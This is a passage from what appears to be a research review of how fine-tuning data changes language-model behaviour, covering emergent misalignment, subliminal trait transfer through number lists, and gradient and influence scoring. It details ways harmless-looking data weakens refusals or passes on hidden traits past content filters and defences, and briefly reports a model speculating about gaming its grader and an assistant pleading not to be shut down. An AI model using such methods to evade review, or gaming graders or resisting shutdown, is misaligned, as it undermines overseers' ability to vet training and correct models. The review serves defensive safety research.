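| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic says it is working on new training that would improve business ability while keeping the model honest. The case is valuable because it comes from a commercial model and involves a skill customers want, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments. Anthropic does not describe the training material or give a rate of dishonesty with and without it, and the two models may differ in many other ways. The company also refers to "training environments", so the material may have been tasks with rewards rather than written examples.

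The same document describes a "training data review" that examines what the model does during reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. Despite its name, the review is not a check for the dataset problems described above. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of these attempts, had Opus 4.7 summarise them and rate how surprising or concerning they were, and gave researchers the summaries. The most notable finding was that in about 0.1% of attempts the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

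This kind of review comes closer to measuring harmful effects than reading the training text does, because it shows how the model is responding to training while there is still time to change it. But it only covers behaviour on the training tasks. A model that bargains hard in a simulated market may look normal there, and the side effect may appear only when it talks to a customer.

### Personas and ordinary learning

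There are two main explanations for why narrow data changes behaviour elsewhere. According to the persona explanation, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of writer, including honest experts, internet trolls and fictional villains, and fine-tuning data is evidence about which kind to imitate. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, so a model that learns to write like that person also changes its answers about politics and medicine.

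Wang and colleagues found the best-known evidence for this by comparing GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Reasoning models that they had rewarded for bad answers also sometimes mentioned alternative characters, such as a "bad boy" persona, in their reasoning.

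Nadaf tested the idea by intervening during training. To find what to block in the Qwen model, Nadaf gave it the same text with two introductions, one presenting the speaker as reckless and one as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Blocking those differences throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model needs those activations to become misaligned. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so it may have reduced misalignment by preventing that learning rather than by stopping the behaviour from spreading.

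The rival explanation treats emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, in which what a model has learned affects its answers most on prompts that resemble its training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on twelve combinations of model and dataset. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's representations. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data generally drew the most harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning. The correlation would be weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20. They also reported the layer of each model that gave the best result, which makes the correlation stronger.

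The format of the data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote some datasets without changing their meaning, for example by turning bad medical advice into short computer programs that return the same advice. These rewrites cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the training worked only by showing the model that the author gives dangerous advice, the format should have mattered much less.

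They also argue that there is no single "evil" direction in a model's activations. Removing the direction associated with bad medical advice from a model trained on that advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code increased them to 15.3%. This counts against the idea that all harmful datasets activate the same persona, but a model could still learn a different bad persona from each dataset.

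Another of their arguments is less convincing. They prompted the original models to be evil and found that, on average, the harmfulness of the answers no longer depended on distance from the training data. They conclude that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil persona. However, the average combines very different results. In Olmo, one of the four models, the correlation was almost the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

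The two explanations are largely compatible. Similarity to the training data helps predict where a model will misbehave, but does not explain why insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis, or old bird names to talk of telegraphs. The idea of a persona can explain those cases, but it is much less useful for Tulu 3's denial that Franklin invented the lightning rod, which looks like a simple association between a form of question and a form of answer. Dubiński and colleagues combine the two explanations, suggesting that models learn "conditional personas" that appear only when a prompt resembles the training data.

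### Which data each explanation treats as risky

If the persona explanation is right, a dataset's effect depends on what kind of person would have written its answers. The most dangerous data would show someone harming people without being asked to and without an innocent reason, even if each answer is only slightly wrong. The same answers would be safer if the request justified them. Bad behaviour in several subjects should be worse than the same amount in one, since it is better evidence of a general character. Nadaf found that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects did produce more misalignment than keeping it in one.

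Under the ordinary-learning explanation, data is risky if it resembles the prompts the finished model will receive, in subject or format, and contains answers that would be wrong for those prompts. Bad advice in conversational form should therefore be more dangerous to a chatbot than the same advice inside computer code. Unbalanced data is also risky, because training doesn't teach a model to limit a habit if the data never shows where the habit should stop.

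In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to the features behind misalignment. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same material did. Stories about villains therefore seem to be much less dangerous as fine-tuning data than examples of an assistant answering like a villain, even though a content classifier might give both the same label.

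Neither test is enough by itself. A reviewer who looks only for signs of a bad author would approve the 250 corrections about inventors, since a careful and honest person could have written every one. Checking only for similarity to future prompts might lead a reviewer to approve insecure code, the case that started this line of research, for a chatbot that will rarely be asked to program.

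## Traits passed on by data that never mentions them

Cloud and colleagues introduced the term "subliminal learning" in 2025 for cases in which a model picks up a trait by training on another model's output, even though the output has no visible connection with the trait. A reader who knew about the side effects of training on insecure code or old bird names could find their source in the text, but the same reader would find no source for a trait passed on through subliminal learning.

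### The number experiment

Researchers start with a language model that has a trait, usually because they have given it a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You love owls." They ask this model, the teacher, to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. The student names the owl much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

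Cloud and colleagues saw this effect reliably in OpenAI's models and less consistently in open ones. Later researchers produced very strong effects in an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports training it on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. With one training recipe, it then named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 97.9% under their most favourable settings.

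Several controls rule out simpler explanations. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), control students trained on number lists from a model without the trait did not acquire it, so number lists alone do not create the preference. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a teacher's replies, changing only their order, most of the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano disappeared. They also found no transfer when the teacher and student started from different base models, which should not have mattered if the numbers had a meaning that any model could read.

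Researchers mostly study models' preferences for particular animals because these are easy to measure, but other traits are passed on too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model fine-tuned to count letters wrote answers to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A student model trained on those answers became better at counting letters, while a control student, trained on answers from a model without the skill, stayed at its original accuracy of 26.6%. Misaligned behaviour can also spread this way, according to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), so data with no harmful content can have a harmful effect.

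### What a shared starting point guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. The student then takes one small gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some set of inputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out the core of the argument, which for a squared-error loss comes to:

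> (student's step) · d = η × ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the learning rate, and J is the matrix of how fast the outputs on those inputs change with each parameter. The dot product on the left is positive when the student's step points broadly the same way as the teacher's change, and it cannot be negative because the right side is a square. So if the teacher's change was a gradient step on some task, imitating the teacher makes the student better at that task too, or at worst no better, even when the inputs are unrelated to it.

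*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a small network, the teacher, learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher also has some extra outputs that play no part in its training. A second network, the student, learns only to reproduce those extra outputs on images of random noise. It still becomes able to recognise digits, although it never sees one during training.

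The theorem covers only one small step from exactly shared parameters and does not guarantee that later steps will keep pointing the same way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment* reports evidence from the digit experiment that they do, and that this contributes to the transfer. A harder problem is that the formula assumes the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, whereas number lists contain only the tokens the teacher sampled. And a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has not changed its parameters, so strictly there is no parameter change d. The theorem makes subliminal learning in language models less surprising, but it does not prove that it must happen.

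It also does not show that shared starting parameters are necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of small open models that includes versions with different starting parameters and different orders of training data. They counted a student as affected only if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median gain among those affected |
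|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is above chance, so the original finding that traits do not transfer between different models was too strong. But most gains between different models are tiny, and in Pythia the largest gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to write. For number lists, a shared starting point is still the best single predictor of a large effect.

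### Which numbers carry the signal

The earliest explanations focused on particular tokens. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, and training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl". But Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that transfer continued after they removed the entangled tokens. They traced it to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. These make up roughly 5% to 18% of the tokens.

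It is still unclear how much the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The random lists kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, where the result was closer to that of shuffling in GPT-4.1 nano. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why the transfer is so fragile by treating the teacher as almost a random network when it writes numbers, so that any small change to the lists disrupts the signal. That fits the larger models but not Pythia, where a slight excess of some numbers over others is often enough to pass on the bias.

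### Many small correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account, which does not depend on numbers or even on a teacher that writes the data. It begins with a score for each training example. Let p be the prompt, r the response, and s a system prompt that describes a trait:

> score = log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

The score is positive if the trait prompt makes the response more probable. "I really love owls" gets a high score for the owl prompt. The list "482, 971, 675" gets a score very close to zero, but probably not exactly zero.

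A further assumption is that log P(r | p, s) is approximately the dot product of two vectors, one that depends only on the system prompt and one that depends only on the example. The vectors have around 10,000 components, far fewer than the number of possible prompts and responses, and earlier measurements of real models support the approximation. Under this approximation, the score is also a dot product, between the example's vector and the direction v in which the trait prompt pushes the model.

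In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) derive how fine-tuning changes the model. Fine-tuning raises the total log probability of the responses. If the examples' vectors stay almost fixed, it can only do this by moving the model's default state, the one it has with no system prompt, towards the sum of those vectors. Each example's vector may point only very slightly along v, but if most of them do, the sum points clearly along v, and the model ends up behaving as though someone had given it the trait prompt.

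A teacher's number lists meet this condition because the teacher produced them with the trait prompt in place, so on average they are more probable with the prompt than without it. The account also predicts that ordinary data contains examples that lean towards almost any trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on existing preference datasets, which pair a better and a worse answer to each question. They trained models on the pairs that scored highest for a chosen trait. The selected data did not mention the trait, but models trained on English text learned to reply in Spanish, and others took on the persona of an evil ruler. The same selections worked on different model families.

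The sum of scores cannot be the whole explanation. It depends only on the dataset and the teacher, but Feng and colleagues got very different results from the same 25,800 lists when they changed the training recipe. The student that named the cat 87% of the time was trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. With full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, the student named it 3% of the time. A simple sum also gives a repeated list as much weight as a new one, yet in larger adapters 40 passes over 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800.

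### One direction in the activations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compares steering vectors for the teacher and student models. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference in its activations with and without the trait prompt, and the student's by averaging the difference that fine-tuning made to its activations. The two vectors pointed in similar directions and grew more similar during training. A student trained on lists from a neutral teacher showed almost no such similarity.

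Blank and colleagues then removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, with the trait prompt still in place, and this prevented nearly all of the transfer. When they added the vector to a model with no trait prompt, its lists did pass on the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along the student's own vector removed over half of the acquired behaviour. This is good causal evidence that a single direction accounts for much of the transfer, though they do not claim that it accounts for all of it.

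Their account also predicts which traits will pass on. For some of the 16 animals tested, including raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the original Qwen model hardly changes its stated preferences, and students did not learn a preference for any of these four. Across all 16, the correlation between how well the vector steered the model and how much the student learned was 0.75. But Tang and colleagues found that a similar correlation in Pythia was no longer detectable once they allowed for how strongly the teacher showed the preference, so differences between teachers may explain part of the correlation.

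Blank and colleagues explain the failure to pass traits between different models as follows. Adding a vector to a model has some effects that follow from the vector's meaning, such as more talk of cats, and others that are accidents of that model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. The filter removes the first kind, and the second kind can pass on the trait only to a model with the same accidents. Consistent with this, steering OLMo towards a trait lowered the probability OLMo gave to Qwen's number lists for that trait.

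### The role of low-rank training

A LoRA adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each of the model's weight matrices. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at a middle rank that varied by animal, and absent under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and too fragile to transfer traits reliably between models.

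Later evidence contradicts that conclusion. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. With 500,000 lists instead of 10,000, the trait transferred strongly at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues independently found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia. They used plain gradient descent, so their result also counts against Blank and colleagues' suggestion that the effect needs an optimiser that scales the step for each parameter, such as Adam.

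LoRA clearly makes a difference, but it appears to be one case of a broader effect. Feng and colleagues got similar increases by penalising large changes to the adapter, and by adding more distinct lists. They suggest that all three make a student less likely to memorise its examples and more likely to change in one simple way that accounts for many of them. A general liking for cats may be such a change.

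Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the system prompt, and this finding has held up better. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on wolf numbers with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the model mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's usual prompt, the figure never exceeded 1% at any adapter rank they tried, well below the original model's 8.9%. In models trained with Qwen's usual prompt, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. A developer who tested a model with a different system prompt from the one used in training could easily miss the trait.

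### How far the accounts fit together

These accounts can all be partly right, because they mostly address different questions. The log-linear account is about why unrelated text carries a trait, the steering account is about how the student stores it, and the LoRA results are about which training recipes make it appear. Together they suggest that if a trait prompt shifts a model's activations in roughly one direction, it should also shift the probabilities of its responses in a simple, consistent way, and that an adapter limited to a single direction is well suited to learning that shift.

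The two accounts disagree most clearly about transfer between unrelated models. Syla and Li's log-linear account treats the examples' vectors as approximately the same in every model, so data that leans towards a trait for one model should do so for others. Blank and colleagues expect this only where the text keeps some of the trait's meaning. Results from number lists mostly support Blank and colleagues, while results from selected preference pairs support the log-linear account. Scoring the same datasets with several different models would help settle the question. If number lists lean towards the owl only for models in the teacher's family, the log-linear account can still hold, but its assumption of shared vectors cannot.

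Another test would use traits that are hard to reduce to one direction, such as letter counting, a skill that adding a fixed vector might not be able to supply. If a student keeps the skill after researchers remove its steering vector, the steering-vector account explains how preferences pass on but not how every trait does. The same test would be useful for the students that learned from 500,000 lists under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found that the changes to these students' parameters did not reduce to a few directions, unlike those in many of the other successful students, but their activations might still have shifted along a single direction.

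### Why checking rows one at a time fails

A single row can reveal very little. Suppose, for illustration, that the owl prompt makes a teacher's average number list 1% more probable, giving an average score of 0.01. By the usual statistical approximation, the scores of individual lists would then vary by about 0.14 in either direction. Someone who already suspected owls and could run the teacher would be right only 53% of the time when judging from one list whether the prompt had been in place, compared with 50% by guessing. Over 10,000 lists, the total score would be about 100 with a typical variation of only 14, so they could judge with almost no doubt.

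A content classifier is much less able to detect the trait, because it has neither a suspected trait to check for nor the teacher's probabilities. Better training would not help, since each list is harmless to read and to train on alone, and deleting any one of them would leave the effect almost unchanged. A reviewer could correctly judge all 10,000 rows harmless and still approve a dataset that changes the model. Divergence tokens carry more of the signal than others, but finding them requires comparing teachers with different traits, and to a reader they are just numbers. The dataset as a whole provides more evidence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recovered prompts describing a hidden trait from the combined data, so it may be possible to predict such effects before training.

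In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found such transfer even between models from different families, and they report that it survived all eleven defences they tested on the data.

When developers cannot tell from the text whether a dataset is safe, they can use its origin as evidence. Number lists written by a misaligned copy of the model being trained are a greater risk than similar-looking lists written by an ordinary copy or an unrelated model. Developers therefore have reason to record which model wrote the data, which base model that model came from and what instructions it had.

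Knowing which model produced the data is still only evidence of what a student will learn from it. Tang and colleagues also tried a form of training in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for every possible next token. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher built from a different model passed on more of the trait than a teacher built from the student's own model. Teachers with about the same preference for an animal also passed on very different amounts of it, depending on where their own training documents had stated the preference. Testing a teacher's behaviour is therefore not enough to show what a student will learn from its data.

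For number lists, some precautions work even if nobody has identified the trait. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the transfer. The transfer also depends on the training recipe, which may change after a dataset has passed a check. A developer who tested Feng and colleagues' 25,800 lists with full fine-tuning would have seen almost no effect, but a customer who later trained a small LoRA adapter on the same file could have ended up with a model that names the cat nearly nine times in ten.

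## Scoring examples by loss and gradient

Once a developer has chosen a model, they can run each training example through it and measure the loss and gradient. These are the easiest things to measure because ordinary training code already computes both. The gradient usually predicts harm much better than the loss does, because it shows how training on an example would change the model.

### What loss leaves out

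A high loss means the model assigns the example a low probability, but it does not show how training on the example would change the model. Suppose a user asks how to break into a house, and the data contains both a set of instructions and a refusal written in rhyming verse. A chat model might assign both responses the same low probability, and therefore the same high loss, even though training on the instructions would weaken its refusals and training on the verse probably would not.

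Loss and gradient scores are useful for finding mislabeled examples. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, gave wrong labels to a tenth of the pictures in an image dataset. They then ranked every picture by how much training on it lowered the loss on that same picture. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels. But an example's loss doesn't always indicate whether it is harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that removing the highest-loss or lowest-loss rows from three bad-advice datasets made little or no difference to how misaligned the trained models became, and that ranking the rows by length worked no better.

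### Weighting examples by a safety loss

Loss is more informative when it is tied to something known to be safe. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give every fine-tuning example a weight and look for the weights that keep the trained model's loss low on a separate set of safe examples:

> choose the weights w that minimise the average loss of M(w) on the safe examples,
> where M(w) is the model that minimises the w-weighted loss on the fine-tuning data

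Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every possible set of weights. Shen and colleagues instead adjust the weights while training two copies of the model, the first on the safe examples and the weighted data, and the second on the weighted data only. They raise an example's weight if its loss is lower under the first copy than under the second, and reduce it if its loss is higher, because the example then probably conflicts with the safe ones. The developer then keeps the examples with the highest weights and fine-tunes on them as usual. To save memory, the researchers used only the first copy in their main experiments, and lowered each example's weight in proportion to its loss under that copy.

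In one experiment, the researchers mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions from a dataset called SlimOrca with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 80% of this mix with the highest weights. On harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model fine-tuned on the whole mix 69% of the time. When the 80% was chosen at random, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers 56% of the time.

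This result is less impressive than it looks. The safe examples also came from SlimOrca, so the weights may partly have separated examples by source rather than by safety. Training on much less data also helped on its own. With another model, keeping a random 20% of the mix raised the preference rate on two safety tests by an average of 15.2 points, compared with about 14.5 for the 20% with the highest weights. SEAL had a clear advantage only when the researchers kept 80%.

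SEAL made little difference on data with no harmful content. After fine-tuning on 90% of such a dataset, Llama 2 did slightly worse on harmful requests with SEAL's selection than with a random one (52.6% against 53.5%), and about two points better on another safety test. So there is fair evidence that SEAL can find openly unsafe rows, which a content classifier could also find, but hardly any evidence that it can find harmful rows that look harmless. SEAL is also slow. Learning the weights took 14 to 20 hours, while fine-tuning on the whole mix took 16.

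### The effect of one training step

Gradients make it possible to estimate the effect of one example on another directly. Let z be a training example and z′ a reference example, such as a harmful answer that the model should not give. Write θ for the model's parameters, η for the learning rate and g(z) for the gradient of the loss on z. Training on z for one step changes the parameters to

> θ_new = θ − η g(z)

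If the step is small, the loss on z′ changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

> loss(z′, θ_new) ≈ loss(z′, θ) + g(z′) · (θ_new − θ)

Putting the first line into the second gives

> loss(z′, θ) − loss(z′, θ_new) ≈ η g(z) · g(z′)

So one training step on z lowers the loss on z′ by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. If the dot product is positive, training on z makes z′ more probable. For example, if z is a packing list and z′ is a guide to burglary, training on the packing list would then make the burglary guide slightly more probable, even if the two texts share no words.

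The formula assumes a single small step of plain gradient descent on a single example. Under those conditions it can be very accurate. Garima and colleagues tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. Fine-tuning a language model, however, takes many steps, each on a batch of examples, and every step changes the gradients of all later examples.

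The formula also ignores interactions between examples, so near-copies of a row all get the same high score. Deleting just one of them would barely improve the model.

### From one step to a whole training run

There are several ways to extend the formula to a full training run. Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, adds up the dot products for every step that uses z. Replaying every step is impractical, so the usual version uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

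> TracIn(z, z′) = sum over checkpoints i of η_i g_i(z) · g_i(z′)

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the theory behind TracIn unrealistically assumes plain gradient descent with one example per step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. A more basic problem for someone screening new data is that these checkpoints do not exist until the model has trained on that data.

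Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, get around this by first training briefly on a random 5% of the data and using the checkpoints from that run. They also adapt the formula to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. They wanted to find data that teaches a particular skill, given a few examples of it. Training on the highest-scoring 5% of a large instruction collection often worked better than training on all of it.

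Xia and colleagues also found that the plain dot product strongly favours short responses. A response's gradient is an average over its tokens, and this average tends to be larger when the response is short. They correct for this by scaling every gradient to the same size before taking the dot product, which gives the cosine similarity.

Influence functions, an older idea from statistics, answer a different question. They estimate how the finished model would change if z had slightly more weight in the training data and training ran to its best solution again. For a measured quantity f, such as the loss on a harmful answer, the estimate is

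> influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives less weight to changes that would raise the loss on many other examples.

The derivation assumes that one best set of parameters exists and that training has reached it. Neither is true of large language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore treat the result as describing small changes around the parameters that training produced. They used an approximation to the Hessian, EK-FAC, to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test they looked for the training texts that most influenced an assistant's plea not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts only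 shared words with the plea, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top text was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), however, Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They blame approximation errors and incomplete training, but also the deeper problem that a change in a model's parameters does not reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. This last problem affects every score in this section, because they all predict changes in probability, and a harmful answer can become more probable without the model ever giving it.

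### The Alpaca experiment

He et al. used the one-step formula to find training data that looks harmless but weakens a model's refusals. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use the method as a baseline. They first used keyword filters to remove openly harmful rows and refusals from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. For reference examples, they took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each one with a harmful answer, and separately with safe responses that refused or explained why the model should not help.

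They then computed a gradient for every candidate row and every reference example. They counted only the loss on the first ten tokens of each response, because the opening usually shows whether a model is going to refuse. They scaled the gradients to the same size, as in LESS, after finding that unscaled ones favoured short responses. Finally, they averaged the harmful references into one gradient and the safe references into another, and gave each row a two-sided score:

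> score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

They also tried a simpler method, which selects the rows whose representations are most similar to those of the harmful references. It uses no safe references and needs no gradients, so it takes much less computing power.

For each method, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 selected rows and tested it on 520 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-3.5 gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness scores. The table shows the average attack success rate over five runs.

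| 100 rows used for fine-tuning | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest two-sided gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest two-sided gradient score | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Highest one-sided gradient score | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest one-sided gradient score | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| Most similar representations | 71.0% | 31.8% |

The one-sided score, which leaves out the safe references, ranked the rows badly. The lowest-scoring rows should have been the safest, but in both datasets they did more damage than the highest-scoring ones.

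Representations worked slightly better than gradients on Alpaca and much worse on Dolly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, representations ranked the problems in the wrong order. The 100 problems most similar to the harmful references led to an attack success rate of 18.3%, and the 100 least similar led to 47.3%. The two-sided gradient score ranked the same problems correctly, with attack success rates of 53.4% for the highest-scoring and 19.4% for the lowest-scoring.

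### Why safe references matter

He and colleagues suspected that something besides harmfulness was affecting the one-sided score, but did not identify it. One likely candidate is what a harmful answer and a refusal share. Both respond to the same request, in the same language and on the same subject, so their gradients should partly point the same way.

A made-up model with only two parameters shows how this could reverse a ranking. Let the harmful reference have the gradient (0.8, 0.6) and the safe reference (0.8, −0.6). They agree on the first parameter and disagree on the second. Now take three candidate rows:

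| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product with harmful reference | Dot product with safe reference | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| b | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| c | (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 |

The one-sided score is the dot product with the harmful reference, so it ranks the examples b, a, c. But training on example a makes the harmful answer and the refusal more probable by the same amount, so it should have little effect on which one the model gives. Training on example c makes the harmful answer more probable and the refusal less probable, and the two-sided score ranks it first.

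Subtracting the two dot products is the same as taking one dot product with the difference between the references, g_harm − g_safe. Whatever the references share cancels out, which leaves (0, 1.2) in this example. Real gradients have billions of components, and nobody has shown that this is what went wrong in Alpaca, but it would explain why adding refusals to the references helped so much.

### Lists and mathematics

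Most of the rows that He and colleagues selected were lists or mathematics. When the reference examples were about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca rows ranked by gradient were requests for a list. When the reference examples contained hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions.

To test whether these formats were responsible, He et al. fine-tuned the model on 100 random Alpaca lists, which gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and on 100 random mathematics questions, which gave 56.3%. They also rewrote the responses in 100 random rows as lists, for example by putting "1." at the start. This raised the rate from 13% to 55.5%, although the content had hardly changed. They suggest that a model's refusals depend heavily on its first few words, so teaching it to begin with "1." may be enough to stop it from beginning with "I'm sorry".

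*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* offers another explanation, arguing that the damage comes from training on a set of very similar examples, which the model overfits. The researchers sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of rows with similar representations, without using any harmful references. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 random rows from a cluster of lists gave a harmfulness score of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 rows chosen by He and colleagues' representation method. On Dolly, the scores were 68.7% and 52.3%.

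If a row is dangerous partly because it resembles the rows around it, a score for single rows cannot fully measure that danger. However, the experiment drew its Alpaca rows from a cluster of lists, so it does not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the list format. Testing equally uniform clusters in several other formats would help separate the two.

Rows selected with one model also damaged others. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Google's Gemma on the Alpaca rows they had selected using Llama 2's gradients. The attack success rate was 43.3% for Llama 3, compared with 25.9% for random rows, and 48.8% for Gemma, compared with 34.2%. The extra damage was much smaller than in Llama 2, where the selected rows raised the rate by over 50 points.

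### Bad advice in OLMo 3

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026) applied gradient scores to emergent misalignment in newer models. The researchers used three of OpenAI's synthetic datasets of wrong advice, on careers, cars and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples from one dataset at a time. They asked each trained model 44 general questions, ten times each, and had another model score how well each answer agreed with human values.

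These answers served as the reference examples. The researchers weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question, so answers above and below the average counted in opposite directions. This weighting cancels what all the answers have in common, much as He and colleagues' safe references do. They scored each training row by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the combined gradient, and also with EK-FAC. To check the scores, they removed or kept different parts of the data and retrained the model 12 times for each test.

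| Career advice used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All rows | about 45% |
| Random 20% removed | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |

Removing the least influential rows made the model worse, presumably because the remaining rows were more harmful on average. The difference was larger when the researchers trained only on a small part of the data. One selection of 5% of the bad advice gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another gave only 20%. Low-influence rows can still be harmful, since training on the least influential fifth of the dataset also produced a misaligned model.

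WildGuard did worse as a filter, even when the researchers ranked rows by its probabilities instead of its labels. Removing the career advice it scored as most harmful had no significant effect. The researchers also tested a mixture of half good and half bad advice, which WildGuard could separate almost perfectly. EK-FAC was clearly worse at telling good advice from bad, yet removing its top-ranked fifth left models slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top fifth. The bad rows that EK-FAC did find apparently contributed more to the misalignment.

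It is hard to see why some rows matter more than others. One of the most influential advises a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to spend six months watching home renovation shows, and one of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influential rows tend to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but selecting rows by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. Influential rows may have a larger effect partly because they teach the bad advice better. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

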